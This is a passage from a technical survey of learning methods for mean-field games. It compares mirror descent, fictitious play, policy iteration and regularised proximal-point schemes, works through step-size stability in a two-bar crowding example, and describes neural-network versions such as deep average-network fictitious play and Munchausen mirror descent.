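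⟨π, Q^k⟩ − (1/α) · KL(π ‖ π^k).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/π′(a)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The proof takes one line. Taking logarithms of the rescaling formula and averaging under any policy π gives

⟨π, Q^k⟩ − (1/α) · KL(π ‖ π^k) = (1/α) · log Z − (1/α) · KL(π ‖ π^(k+1)).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π^(k+1).

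In this form, mirror descent looks for a policy with high values under current play and penalizes it for moving away from the previous policy. The penalty is 1/α per unit of divergence, so a small α means small steps. An action with probability zero could never come back, because the penalty for using it would be infinite. The method therefore has to start from a policy that uses every action.

The KL form also shows why evaluation is enough to make progress. The old policy is itself a candidate in the maximisation and pays no charge, so the new policy must do at least as well:

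⟨π^(k+1), Q^k⟩ ≥ ⟨π^k, Q^k⟩ + (1/α) · KL(π^(k+1) ‖ π^k).

This holds in every state and at every time step, so a player who uses the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards does no worse than with the old policy throughout. Using the new policy for a second step, then a third, cannot lower the total either. Against the population μ^k, the whole new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one, whatever the step size. But the other players make the same change, so μ^k no longer describes the population.

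### Policy iteration with a running total

Policy iteration, a classical method for single-player decision problems, also alternates evaluation and improvement. In a mean-field game, it computes the population that the current policy produces and the policy's Q-function against that population, then switches to the action with the highest value in each state. Guo and Laurière describe mirror descent as a modification of this scheme that replaces the greedy choice with a softmax and the latest Q-function with the cumulative one.

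| Method | Values in each round | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | Optimal values against the latest population | Take the action with the highest value |
| Fictitious play | Optimal values against the average population | Take the action with the highest value, which then enters the average |
| Policy iteration | Values of the current policy | Take the action with the highest value |
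| Boltzmann policy iteration | Values of the current policy | Play a softmax of the latest values |
| Online mirror descent | Values of the current policy | Play a softmax of the total of all values so far |

In the two-bar example, the two kinds of value are equal, so policy iteration alternates between A and B forever, as fixed-point iteration does. With a very large α, the softmax in mirror descent picks the bar with the higher total payoff, not the higher latest payoff, so the crowd goes to A, B, A, A and B, the same replies as in fictitious play.

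Using the softmax without the total removes the swings but misses the equilibrium. At the equilibrium both bars have a payoff of 0.65, and a softmax of two equal values gives an even split. Boltzmann policy iteration therefore settles where A's payoff is still higher, at m ≈ 0.55 for a temperature of 1. Mirror descent reaches m = 0.65 by applying the same softmax to the total, which still includes the lead of 0.619 that A built up in the early rounds, when its payoff was higher. This lead keeps the shares unequal even when the payoffs are equal.

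Guo and Laurière point out that the usual proof for policy iteration does not carry over to mean-field games. In a single-player problem each improvement is permanent, but in a mean-field game every change of policy also changes the rewards. Mirror descent has the same difficulty and deals with it by changing the policy slowly, so it depends heavily on the step size.

### How large the step can be

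Near the equilibrium of the two-bar game, the effect of the step size can be worked out by hand. Each update adds α times the payoff difference to the lead:

L^(k+1) = L^k + α · (1.3 − 2m^k).

Suppose the share at A is 0.65 + e for some small error e. The payoff difference is then −2e, so the lead changes by −2αe. The share changes by m(1 − m) for each unit of lead, which is 0.2275 at m = 0.65. The share therefore changes by −0.455αe, and the new error is

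e′ ≈ (1 − 0.455α) · e.

| Step size α | Factor per round | Rounds to cut a small error tenfold | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.955 | 50 | Slow approach from one side |
| 1 | 0.545 | 4 | Steady approach from one side |
| 2.2 | about 0 | 1 | Nearly exact correction |
| 4 | −0.82 | 12 | Overshoots by less each time |
| 5 | −1.275 | never | Swings between 0.42 and 0.88 |

The best step size is 1/0.455 ≈ 2.2. Starting from an even split, it brings the share to 0.659 after one update and to 0.65005 after two. The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the method is unstable for α above about 4.4. With α = 5, the share ends up alternating between 0.42 and 0.88, where exploitability is 0.26 and 0.40 respectively, worse than at the even split.

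This calculation covers only small errors, but the threshold holds for every starting point that puts some of the crowd at each bar. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied the same update for drivers choosing between two roads whose costs rise with traffic. Their rule for the share x on the first road is

x ← x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))),

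where b is the equilibrium share and a grows with both the learning rate and the amount of traffic. The two-bar game is the case a = 2α and b = 0.65. They show that the equilibrium repels nearby shares when a is above 2/(b(1 − b)), which here means α above 4.4. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) gives the other half of the result: below the threshold, the equilibrium attracts every starting share strictly between 0 and 1.

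Chotibut and colleagues trace the instability to drivers acting in unison. Everyone on the crowded road has a reason to leave, and if they all respond strongly at once, the other road becomes crowded instead. When a is large enough, the result depends on the equilibrium. If the equilibrium is an even split, the crowd alternates between two shares. Otherwise, the shares eventually become chaotic as a increases, with cycles of every length. In all these cases, the average share over time still converges exactly to the equilibrium, but the drivers do not get equilibrium payoffs. In the bar example with α = 5, the shares average 0.65, and the average visitor earns about 0.55 instead of 0.65.

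Even if the equilibrium is unknown, any α below 4 is stable in a two-bar game whose payoffs fall at this rate, because m(1 − m) never exceeds ¼. Convergence is slow when the equilibrium is lopsided, because m(1 − m) is then small. If the equilibrium put 99% of the crowd at A, α = 1 would remove only 2% of a small error per round.

The limit on α depends on the scale of the rewards. If the bars' payoffs were 100 times as large, the threshold would be 0.044. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that, for two identical roads whose cost grows as the p-th power of traffic, the learning rate must shrink in inverse proportion to the highest cost the network can reach. With cubic costs, doubling the number of drivers cuts the limit to one eighth. Long games have a similar effect, because a Q-function adds up the rewards of all remaining steps. Perolat and colleagues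 used α = 0.0001 for a building evacuation with 10,000 time steps. On randomly generated games, they found that α = 1 was sometimes unstable, while α = 0.1 was reliably fast.

When players prefer to be where others are, no step size α makes the even split stable. With a reward of m at A and 1 − m at B, a small departure from the even split grows by a factor of 1 + α/2 each round, and the crowd gathers at one bar. Guo and Laurière add that convergence proofs for continuous learning time do not establish convergence for the algorithm used in practice, which needs its own analysis of the step size.

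### Tracking values and tracking policies

Fictitious play and mirror descent both learn from the whole history. In one-shot games, fictitious play replies to the average population, while mirror descent replies to the average payoffs. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021) describe this difference in *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, where they call mirror descent dual averaging.

If payoffs are linear in the population, the average of the past payoffs equals the payoff at the average population. In the first three rounds of fictitious play at the two bars, the shares at A were 0.5, 1 and 0. The payoffs were 0.8, 0.3 and 1.3 at A, a total of 2.4, and 0.5, 1 and 0 at B, a total of 1.5. Dividing by three gives 0.8 and 0.5, the payoffs at the average share of 0.5. Fictitious play therefore picks the action with the highest total payoff, which sends the whole crowd to A. From the same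 history, mirror descent with α = 1 plays a softmax of the same totals, which sends 71% of the crowd to A.

The total payoff after k rounds is k times the average, so a softmax of α times the total is a softmax of the average payoffs at temperature 1/(αk). In linear one-shot games, mirror descent is therefore fictitious play with a smoothed reply, where the smoothing fades as 1/k. Hadikhanloo and colleagues study this kind of process as "vanishingly regularized" fictitious play. The two methods still have different histories, because each method's replies produce its own populations. The smoothed replies settle down, while fictitious play's exact best replies keep jumping and only their average settles.

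Even without dynamics, mirror descent and fictitious play differ when payoffs are nonlinear in the population. Mirror descent uses the average of past payoffs, while fictitious play uses the payoff at the average population. With a crowding term such as −log μ, these two quantities are not equal, which is also why payoff tables fail in mean-field PSRO.

Fictitious play and mirror descent differ more in games with several time steps, because a Q-function then also depends on what the player will do later. Fictitious play uses optimal values, which assume the best possible continuation. Mirror descent adds up values that assume the player keeps following the current policy. Suppose a player can stay at home for a reward of 0.7 or walk into town, where bar A gives a reward of 0.8 and bar B gives 0.5, regardless of the crowd. The best plan is to walk into town and go to A, and computing a best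 response finds it in the first round.

Mirror descent starts with a player who chooses between the two bars in town with equal probability, so the walk is worth only 0.65, less than staying at home. With α = 1, the probability of going out therefore falls at first, to 0.479 after three updates. Meanwhile the player's choice of bar improves, and the value of the walk rises to 0.672, 0.694 and 0.713. The total value of going out overtakes that of staying at home after the sixth update, and its lead keeps growing. Improvements in later decisions thus take several updates to affect earlier ones, and computing a best response avoids this delay.

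Mirror descent can add up past Q-functions with equal weight, whereas fictitious play must weight past policies by state visits when it averages them. A Q-function gives the value of an action to an agent already in the state, so it doesn't need to be weighted by how many agents are there. The backward recursion also updates the totals in states that no agent visits, where fictitious play's averaging formula leaves the policy undefined.

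Mirror descent also recomputes the population from the current policy in every round, so the two always match. In fictitious play, the recovered policy may not reproduce the average population in games like the epidemic. Matching does not guarantee convergence, but it means the exploitability of the current policy and population is well defined in every round.

### When the totals are slow to turn

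A drawback of the running total is that a large lead takes many rounds to undo. Suppose bar A hires a band, and its payoff is 1 higher than B's on each of 50 evenings, whatever the crowd does. With α = 1, A's lead reaches 50. The band then leaves, and the payoffs return to 1.3 − m and m. Almost everyone is still at A, where the payoff is now 0.3 against 1 at B, so the lead falls by only 0.7 per evening. After 64 more evenings the lead is still 5.2, which keeps 99.4% of the crowd at A with an exploitability of 0.69. The share at A takes about ten more evenings to come near 0.65.

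A smaller step size does not fix this, because it shrinks the lead and the corrections in the same proportion. Fictitious play recovers sooner in this example because it stores populations, which it can evaluate again under the new payoffs. Its best reply switches to B on the first evening after the band leaves, and the average share falls to 0.65 after 27 evenings. The totals in mirror descent still include payoffs from before the band left.

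This can happen even when the rewards stay fixed, because the other players' behaviour can change. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has two actions and the payoffs depend on a small parameter δ. The first player's safe action always gives a loss of about one half, while the risky one gives a loss of 0 or 1 depending on the opponent's action. At equilibrium, the first player almost always chooses the safe action, with probability 1/(1 + δ), and the opponent plays each action about half the time.

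Early in learning, the opponent's play makes the risky action worse, and the first player moves to the safe one. The opponent's two actions then differ in payoff by only about δ, so the opponent moves back towards the even mixture very slowly. Meanwhile, the safe action's lead keeps growing. By the time the opponent reaches the equilibrium mixture, that lead is far too large for the first player to respond, and the opponent goes well past the equilibrium. In a run with δ = 0.01, the probability of the safe action came within e^(−50) of 1, and the simulation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

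Cai and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently small δ such a game leaves the current policies a constant distance from equilibrium even after 1/δ rounds. The current policy therefore cannot have a guarantee that depends only on the number of actions and rounds. Their theorem covers "optimistic" versions of the method, which count the latest payoff twice. In two-player zero-sum games the current policies of these versions eventually converge, whereas those of the plain version do not converge at all. The averages over all rounds still approach equilibrium quickly. The theorem does not establish how common such leads are in mean-field games where crowding lowers the reward, since this effect adds a force towards equilibrium that zero-sum games lack.

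The total itself is the cause, since the current policy can be evaluated without keeping one. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent also uses only the current payoffs, but it starts each step from the current policy and projects the result back onto the set of probability vectors. The projection removes any push beyond probability 1, so no lead can build up. Cai and colleagues note that its current policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, with no dependence on δ. The plain projected step does equally well once the band has left. With α = 1, it goes from everyone at A to a share of 0.65 in one evening.

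With the softmax, a simple remedy is to multiply the old total by a factor slightly below 1 before each addition. With a factor of 0.9, the band's 50 evenings build a lead of just under 10, and the share at A is back to about 0.65 ten evenings after the band leaves. But the share then settles at 0.625, with an exploitability of 0.019, because a total that fades at this rate can sustain a lead only while A's payoff is higher than B's. A softmax of the current payoffs at temperature 0.1 settles at the same point.

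## The case for policy iteration on a regularised game

In the two-bar game, a softmax of the current payoffs at temperature 0.1 settles with 62.5% of the crowd at A, below the equilibrium share of 65%. That outcome is the exact equilibrium of a regularised game, which gives players a small bonus for choosing at random. A third approach to learning works on such games. The best reply in a regularised game changes gradually with the crowd, so a method can evaluate and improve the current policy without using earlier rounds or computing exact best responses. The regularised equilibrium still differs from the true one, but a second loop can remove the difference.

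### Policy iteration when the population moves

In a single-player problem, policy iteration stops after finitely many rounds because each new policy is at least as good as the last and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. In a mean-field game, each new policy is an improvement only against the population of the round in which it was computed, so the crowd at the two bars alternates forever.

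Policy iteration does better when players move continuously and partly at random. Cacace, Camilli and Goffi (2020), in *A policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, consider players who choose their velocity while noise of strength ε pushes them about. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the forward equation for the crowd's density under the current velocities.
2. Solve the backward equation for the value of those velocities against that density.
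3. At every place and time, choose the best velocity given the slope of the value function.

Because the cost of speed is convex, there is a single best velocity, which changes smoothly with the value function. The first two steps are also linear equations. Camilli and Tang (2021), in *Rates of convergence for the policy iteration method for Mean Field Games*, note that without crowding this procedure is Newton's method, whose error roughly squares in each round near the solution. Cacace and colleagues show that with crowding it is Newton's method without the terms for how density changes affect costs and how velocity changes affect density. Leaving out these terms separates the two equations, so each round takes less computation but more rounds are needed.

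In a one-dimensional test, Newton's method needed 5 rounds and policy iteration needed 24 or 25. Newton's method was faster on a grid of 200 points, taking 0.034 seconds against 0.079 for policy iteration, but slower on 10,000 points, taking 619 seconds against 198. The test somewhat favours policy iteration because the best velocity had an explicit formula.

Cacace and colleagues also state that, for bounded crowding costs, some subsequence of rounds converges to an equilibrium, and that the whole sequence does so if the game is strictly monotone. Their proof has a gap because it takes the limits of the policies and value functions along the same subsequence, but each round's policy comes from the previous round's value function. If odd and even rounds approach different limits, neither limit has to be an equilibrium.

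A small example shows that this can happen. Suppose a crowd is spread evenly around a ring of length 1, where moving at speed v costs v²/2 and being at a point with density m costs F(m). If F is increasing, the even spread is the only equilibrium. If the current velocities carry slightly too many people to one side, the cost there rises and the next velocities point away from it. Solving the two linear equations for a small ripple shows that each round reverses the ripple and multiplies its size by F′(1)/(4π²ε²).

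The paper's test uses the crowding cost F(m) = m² and noise ε = 0.3, which give a factor of 0.56, so the ripple dies out. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 5.1, and policy iteration moves away from the only equilibrium even though the game is strictly monotone. Noise in the players' movement therefore helps stabilise policy iteration. In games with a few discrete actions, changing the rewards can have the same effect.

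### A bonus for randomness

Cui and Koeppl change the reward for action a in state x to

r(x, a, μ) − λ · log(π(a | x) / q(a | x)),

where q is a fixed reference policy that uses every action and λ > 0 is the weight of the regularisation. Averaged over actions, the extra term is −λ · KL(π ‖ q), a charge for leaving the reference. If q is uniform, this is the same as a bonus for randomness, up to a constant. Against a fixed population there is exactly one best policy,

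π(a | x) ∝ q(a | x) · exp(Q(x, a)/λ).

Here Q comes from the usual backward recursion, except that a smooth maximum, λ · log Σ_b q(b | x′) · exp(Q(x′, b)/λ), replaces the maximum over the next action b. As λ shrinks, the smooth maximum approaches the ordinary one.

At the two bars with a uniform reference, the regularised equilibrium is the share m that solves

λ · log(m/(1 − m)) = 1.3 − 2m.

The right-hand side is the payoff difference between A and B, so an uneven split survives only if A keeps paying more.

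| Weight λ | Share at A | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.647 | 0.002 |

This bias has an upper bound. At a regularised equilibrium, no player can increase its reward minus the regularisation penalty by switching policy, so switching can raise the reward by no more than it raises the penalty. With a uniform reference policy and |A| actions, the penalty is at most λ · log |A| per time step. Exploitability is therefore at most λ · log |A| times the number of steps, whether or not the game is monotone.

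In games with several steps, the form of the bonus matters too. Suppose again that a player can stay at home for 0.7 or walk into town, where the bars pay 0.8 and 0.5. At λ = 1, a plain entropy bonus, −λ · log π(a | x), makes the walk worth 1.35, mostly because the player can randomise between the bars. If the bonus is replaced by a penalty for deviating from a uniform reference policy, the walk is worth 0.66, and staying at home remains better.

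Cui and Koeppl prove that repeatedly computing the regularised best policy and the population it produces converges if the regularisation weight λ is large enough. The threshold grows with the number of actions and with how strongly values and populations affect each other. In their left-or-right game, the theorem requires λ > 1, but in experiments the iteration converged for λ above about 0.7. In an epidemic game, lowering λ slowed convergence, and when λ was low enough the iteration cycled.

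A variant, Boltzmann iteration, plays a softmax of the ordinary optimal values Q^∗,μ, so it still has to solve a single-player problem in every round. Boltzmann policy iteration avoids this by using the values of the current policy.

Sometimes no regularisation weight λ makes the method both stable and accurate. In Cui and Koeppl's taxi game, most states require one specific action, and the uniform policy has an exploitability of about 35. They found no λ at which the method converged and performed well. Boltzmann policy iteration also produced highly exploitable policies in Guo and Laurière's concert-room runs, although they tested it only at a temperature of 10, where large differences in value barely affect the policy.

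### One evaluation per round

Solving the regularised single-player problem in every round is still expensive. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games*, avoid it by updating the policy and the population together. They look for a stationary equilibrium, meaning a population that stays the same forever if everyone follows the policy. Each iteration does the following:

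1. Evaluate the current policy, including its entropy bonus, against the current estimate of the population.
2. Improve the policy with one softmax step that limits its distance from the previous policy.
3. Compute where the crowd would be after one move under the policy, and shift the population estimate a small part of the way there.

If the population estimate were fixed, the policy steps would lead to the smoothed best response. Because the estimate changes slowly, the policy can stay close to that response. The scheme thus resembles damped iteration with a softmax, except that the response is always slightly out of date. Although the paper's title includes "fictitious play", the scheme never computes a best response.

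After T iterations the error is of order T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many iterations. The guarantee is for the regularised equilibrium, so the bias from regularisation remains. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) lists this guarantee among the results that assume a contraction.

For continuous state spaces, Xie and colleagues represent the population by its average under a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are. This turns the population into a single vector in a function space, which the third step can average directly.

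### Moving the reference policy

A smaller λ reduces the bias but makes the game harder to solve. The alternative is to keep λ fixed and replace the reference. The first round uses a uniform reference, and the solution of each round becomes the reference for the next. If σ^k is the solution after k rounds, σ^(k+1) is the equilibrium of the game with the penalty λ · KL(π ‖ σ^k). In optimisation theory, this is known as a proximal-point method. With λ = 1, the two-bar game gives the following results.

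| Rounds | Share at A | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.629 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.647 | 0.002 |

The bias disappears because the regularisation penalty is zero when the policy equals its reference. Each round uses the previous policy σ^k as the reference and sets σ^(k+1)(a) ∝ σ^k(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). As with mirror descent, a policy that a round leaves unchanged is therefore an equilibrium of the original game.

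The same formula shows how close the method is to online mirror descent. In terms of A's lead L over B, the two updates at the bars are

mirror descent: L^(k+1) = L^k + α · (1.3 − 2m^k)

proximal point: L^(k+1) = L^k + (1/λ) · (1.3 − 2m^(k+1)).

With α = 1/λ, mirror descent and the proximal-point method differ only in the population that sets the payoffs. Mirror descent uses the population before the step, and the proximal-point method uses the population after it. Numerical analysts call the proximal-point step implicit because the unknown m^(k+1) appears on both sides of the equation. In games with several time steps, the Q-function in the proximal update also includes the penalties for later time steps.

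The implicit proximal-point step cannot overshoot at the two bars. Mirror descent turns a small error e in A's share into about (1 − 0.455α) · e, while the proximal-point update turns it into about e/(1 + 0.455α), which is smaller than e for every α. At α = 5, where mirror descent is unstable, each proximal-point round shrinks the error to about 31% of its previous size. However, each round requires solving a whole regularised game. The method also still has a long memory, in a different form, because the logarithm of σ^k contains the sum of all the earlier Q-values.

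Cui and Koeppl tried this idea in 2021 under the name prior descent. In their epidemic game, the lowest exploitability with a uniform reference was about 0.281. Replacing the reference every 100 iterations, and raising λ each time, reduced this to about 0.068. With a constant λ, the method did not converge within 1,000 iterations. In rock-paper-scissors and the left-or-right game, a constant λ was enough to reach the exact equilibrium. They did not try the method with neural networks, because it adds another loop around a reinforcement-learning problem that already takes a lot of computation.

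### What is proved about the two loops

Isobe, Abe and Ariu use mirror descent for the inner loop, which solves the regularised game for a fixed reference σ. With step size η, their regularised mirror descent evaluates the current policy, including the charges, and sets

π^(t+1)(a | x) ∝ σ(a | x)^(λη) · π^t(a | x)^(1−λη) · exp(η · Q(x, a)).

With a uniform reference, this is mirror descent with a running total that is multiplied by 1 − λη at every step. In the two-bar example with λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the share at A goes from 0.5 to 0.574, 0.604, 0.616 and 0.621, approaching 0.625. Magnetic mirror descent, a method for two-player games, uses a similar pull towards a reference.

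For every η up to some limit η*, each step provably multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − λη/2. This divergence is the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium policy to the current one, averaged over the states that the equilibrium population visits and summed over time. The proof covers monotone games whose transitions do not depend on the crowd and whose rewards change at a bounded rate as the crowd changes.

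The reason is easiest to see in continuous learning time. Write J_λ for the regularised reward, π^λ for the regularised equilibrium policy and μ^λ for its population. The divergence D then satisfies

dD/dt = J_λ(π^t, μ^t) − J_λ(π^λ, μ^t) − λD.

Monotonicity implies that replacing μ^t by μ^λ in both rewards cannot lower their difference. No policy earns a higher reward than π^λ against μ^λ, so the difference is at most zero. This leaves dD/dt ≤ −λD, so D decays exponentially. Discrete steps add an error of order η² · D, and a small enough η keeps this error below half of the decrease in D.

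However, the limit η* is extremely small. Its formula contains the exponential of the number of time steps divided by λ. For two time steps, two actions and a uniform reference, η* is about 0.0001 at λ = 1 and about 2 × 10^(−11) at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the guaranteed factor differs from 1 by only about 10^(−12). The paper's experiments use η = 0.1, so the theorem does not explain their speed.

For the outer loop, Isobe and colleagues state that the current policy itself converges to the set of true equilibria under the exact proximal-point method, but they give no rate. The game need not be strictly monotone. Strict monotonicity would allow only one equilibrium and exclude ordinary single-player problems, where the crowd has no effect on rewards.

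The proof first shows, correctly, that in each round the divergence from any true equilibrium to σ^k falls by at least an amount proportional to how much less reward σ^(k+1) gets than the equilibrium policy against the equilibrium population. It then bounds this shortfall from below by some power of the distance from σ^(k+1) to the equilibrium set. That bound is false in the two-bar game. With 65% of the crowd at A, both bars give a reward of 0.65, so every policy gets the same reward and the shortfall is always zero.

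The argument is complete only for games where every best reply to the equilibrium population is itself an equilibrium policy. The method still converges at the two bars, because the divergence also falls by the KL divergence between successive policies, a term the proof drops. A proof that keeps this term might cover all monotone games.

In practice the inner loop has to stop after a finite number of steps, and no theorem covers the resulting approximate method. Isobe and colleagues tested this method on one standard problem, in which agents on a ring want to be near a bar but avoid crowds. Exploitability levelled off when the reference was fixed, but kept falling when the reference was updated. They conjecture that a convergence rate can be proved.

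Each inner loop starts at the reference, where the charges are zero, so its first step gives σ(a | x) · exp(η · Q(x, a)), the ordinary mirror-descent update with step size η. Stopping after one inner step is therefore online mirror descent, and running the inner loop to convergence is the exact proximal-point method. A proof for the approximate method would have to establish how many inner steps are enough to preserve the stability of the implicit step.

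### Different players and stationary games

Regularisation also gives convergence rates when players are not identical. In a graphon game, a function W(α, β) sets how strongly player β affects player α, so each player faces a different weighted average of the crowd. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game*, analyse mirror descent for monotone games of this kind and prove rates for the current policy after T iterations:

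| Information available | Error after T iterations |
|---|---|
| Exact costs and transition probabilities | 1/T |
| Only the costs and moves that players experience | T^(−1/4) |
| The same, with transitions linear in known features | T^(−1/5) |

The linear case allows very large state spaces. A player who observes only the costs it incurs learns nothing about the actions it did not take. The method corrects for this by dividing each observed cost by the sum of the chosen action's probability and a small constant, which keeps rare actions from producing huge estimates. Halving the error then takes about 16 times as many iterations, compared with twice as many when players have exact information. Policy mirror ascent also combines regularised updates with sampled play.

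Dong and colleagues measure all these errors as divergence from the regularised equilibrium, so a fixed λ leaves the same kind of bias as in the two-bar example. Their 1/T rate is slower in theory than the exponential rate of Isobe and colleagues, but the exponential rate relies on tiny step sizes, which makes the two hard to compare at realistic T.

*Bregman-Projected Mirror Methods for Regularized Stationary Mean-Field Games*, by Al Abdulaziz, Ashrafyan and colleagues (2026), extends regularisation to stationary games in continuous space. It regularises the value function instead of the policy, by adding terms of weight ε that penalise large values and steep slopes. The mirror method updates the density and the value function together, and for each fixed ε it converges to the unique regularised solution if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

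The theorem requires the crowding cost to rise at least as fast as a power of the density, which rules out bounded and logarithmic costs. Al Abdulaziz and colleagues also prove that, as ε goes to zero, the regularised solutions have subsequences that converge to a solution of the original problem. The two results are separate, so they do not yet show how to lower ε during the run. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) covers players who care about long-run average reward. It relies on contraction in the span seminorm, the difference between a function's largest and smallest values. This seminorm suits the setting because adding a constant to all values changes no decision.

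## Storing a sum of values or an average of policies in a neural network

Mirror descent keeps a running sum of values and fictitious play keeps a weighted average of policies, both of which are easy to update entry by entry in a table. Tables become impractical when the state is a square on a very large map, a continuous quantity or a whole population distribution, so neural networks have to replace them. A network stores a function in its weights, but adding or averaging the weights of two networks does not add or average their functions.

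A network with one input x and two hidden units shows why. Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x, even though both networks output x. Networks trained in separate rounds can differ in this way even when they compute the same function.

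Models that are linear in their weights avoid the problem, because adding their weights adds the functions they represent. But when Laurière and colleagues tried a linear model in a game where a crowd spreads out through four rooms, it could not represent the policy well.

Another option is to keep every past network. For mirror descent, each decision in round 200 would then require about 200 network evaluations. Fictitious play needs only one evaluation per decision if each player draws one past best response at random before the game and follows it throughout. This reproduces the average population if the transitions do not depend on the population. But storage still grows by one network per round, and the result is a collection of policies instead of a single policy.

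### Fitting one network to the average policy

In 2022, Laurière and colleagues proposed one remedy for each method. Their version of fictitious play, deep average-network fictitious play (D-AFP), repeats four steps:

1. Compute the population that the current average-policy network produces.
2. Train a best response to that population with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns Q^∗ from sampled moves and rewards.
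3. Let the reply play, and add its state-action pairs to a buffer that also holds pairs from all earlier replies.
4. Train the average-policy network π̄ to predict the actions in the buffer, by minimising the average of −log π̄(a | n, x).

The time step n is an input to the networks, so one network covers the whole game.

The last step recovers the weighting by state visits that fictitious play requires. For a given time and state, let f(a) be the share of buffer entries with action a. The average loss there is

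−Σ_a f(a) · log π̄(a) = −Σ_a f(a) · log f(a) + KL(f ‖ π̄),

which is smallest when π̄ = f. Replies that visit a state more often contribute more entries for it, so f is the visit-weighted average. In the earlier example of a square that 90% of the crowd reaches under one reply and 10% under another, a thousand games with each reply add about 900 entries for "left" and 100 for "right", so the fitted network goes left with a probability of about 90%.

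D-AFP adapts neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver developed in 2016 and applied to poker. Their method updates the best response and the average together at each iteration, while D-AFP updates the population and trains a new best response before each update of the average.

D-AFP computes a best response to the population that the fitted policy produces, so the policy and population always match, even in games like the epidemic, where they may not match in the tabular version.

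The main drawback is the buffer, which grows linearly with the number of rounds, although it can be discarded after training. A fixed-size random sample of all past entries would cap memory use, but each of k replies would then get only about 1/k of the sample, leaving few entries for rarely visited states.

### Holding the running total in one network

Deep Munchausen online mirror descent (D-MOMD) solves this problem for mirror descent without a record of past games. It uses a trick that Nino Vieillard, Olivier Pietquin and Matthieu Geist introduced in 2020 for single-player problems. The trick is named after Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

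The trick works because the current policy already contains the running total. Since π^k is the softmax of the total y^k,

ln π^k(a | x) = y^k(x, a) − log Σ_b exp(y^k(x, b)).

The last term is the same for every action, so it does not affect the next softmax. Adding a multiple of ln π^k to the latest values therefore has the same effect as adding all the earlier values.

Let τ = 1/α be the inverse of the step size, and define Q̃^k = Q^k + τ ln π^k. Laurière and colleagues prove that playing the softmax of Q̃^k/τ gives exactly the policies of mirror descent:

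π^(k+1) = argmax_π [⟨π, Q^k⟩ − τ · KL(π ‖ π^k)]

= argmax_π [⟨π, Q^k + τ ln π^k⟩ − τ · ⟨π, ln π⟩]

= softmax(Q̃^k/τ).

The first line is the KL form of mirror descent. The second follows from expanding the divergence as ⟨π, ln π⟩ − ⟨π, ln π^k⟩ and grouping the π^k term with the values. The third follows because a softmax maximises a linear function plus entropy.

The two-bar game with α = 1 confirms this. After one update, 57.4% of the crowd is at A, and the payoffs are 0.726 at A and 0.574 at B. Adding the log-probabilities, −0.554 and −0.854, to these payoffs gives 0.171 and −0.280. Both sums are about 1.354 below the running totals, 1.526 and 1.074, so A's lead is the same and 61.1% of the crowd goes to A next, as it does with the running totals.

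Training a network also requires a recursion for Q̃^k. Substituting Q^k = Q̃^k − τ ln π^k into the recursion for policy evaluation gives

Q̃ₙ^k(x, a) = r(x, a, μₙ^k) + τ ln πₙ^k(a | x) + Σ_x′ p(x′ | x, a, μₙ^k) · Σ_b πₙ₊₁^k(b | x′) · [Q̃ₙ₊₁^k(x′, b) − τ ln πₙ₊₁^k(b | x′)].

At the last step, only the reward and the first logarithm remain. The first logarithm penalises actions that the current policy rarely takes. The second removes the next step's penalty, which would otherwise affect earlier decisions. The equilibrium therefore stays the same, whereas a fixed entropy bonus would change it.

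The network learns from sampled moves by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. Unlike the target in ordinary deep Q-learning, this target includes the logarithms, and it averages over the next action instead of taking the maximum. Computing the logarithms requires only the previous round's network, so older networks and past games can be discarded.

### Actions that players abandon

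The logarithm causes trouble when players stop using an action, because the action's probability tends to zero and ln π tends to minus infinity. Suppose an action is worth 0.5 less than the best one in every round. Then τ ln π falls by about 0.5 per round, whatever the step size. After 1,000 rounds, the network has to output about −500 for this action while still separating good actions that differ by a few hundredths. Laurière and colleagues found that such large numbers cause errors near equilibrium even when tables are used instead of networks.

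Their solution is to multiply the first logarithm by a factor β between 0 and 1 and leave the second one unchanged. The update becomes

π^(k+1)(a | x) ∝ π^k(a | x)^β · exp(Q(x, a)/τ).

This is the fading total from the band example, and it keeps the logarithms from growing without limit. With β = 0.99 and τ = 1, the logarithm for the action that is 0.5 worse levels off about 50 below the best action's.

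This stability comes at the cost of a regularised game. The same update maximises

⟨π, Q⟩ − βτ · KL(π ‖ π^k) + (1 − β)τ · H(π),

where H(π) = −⟨π, ln π⟩ is the entropy. The KL term disappears once the policy stops changing, but the entropy term remains. The method is therefore mirror descent with step size 1/(βτ) on a game with an entropy bonus of weight λ = (1 − β)τ, and Q includes the bonuses for later steps.

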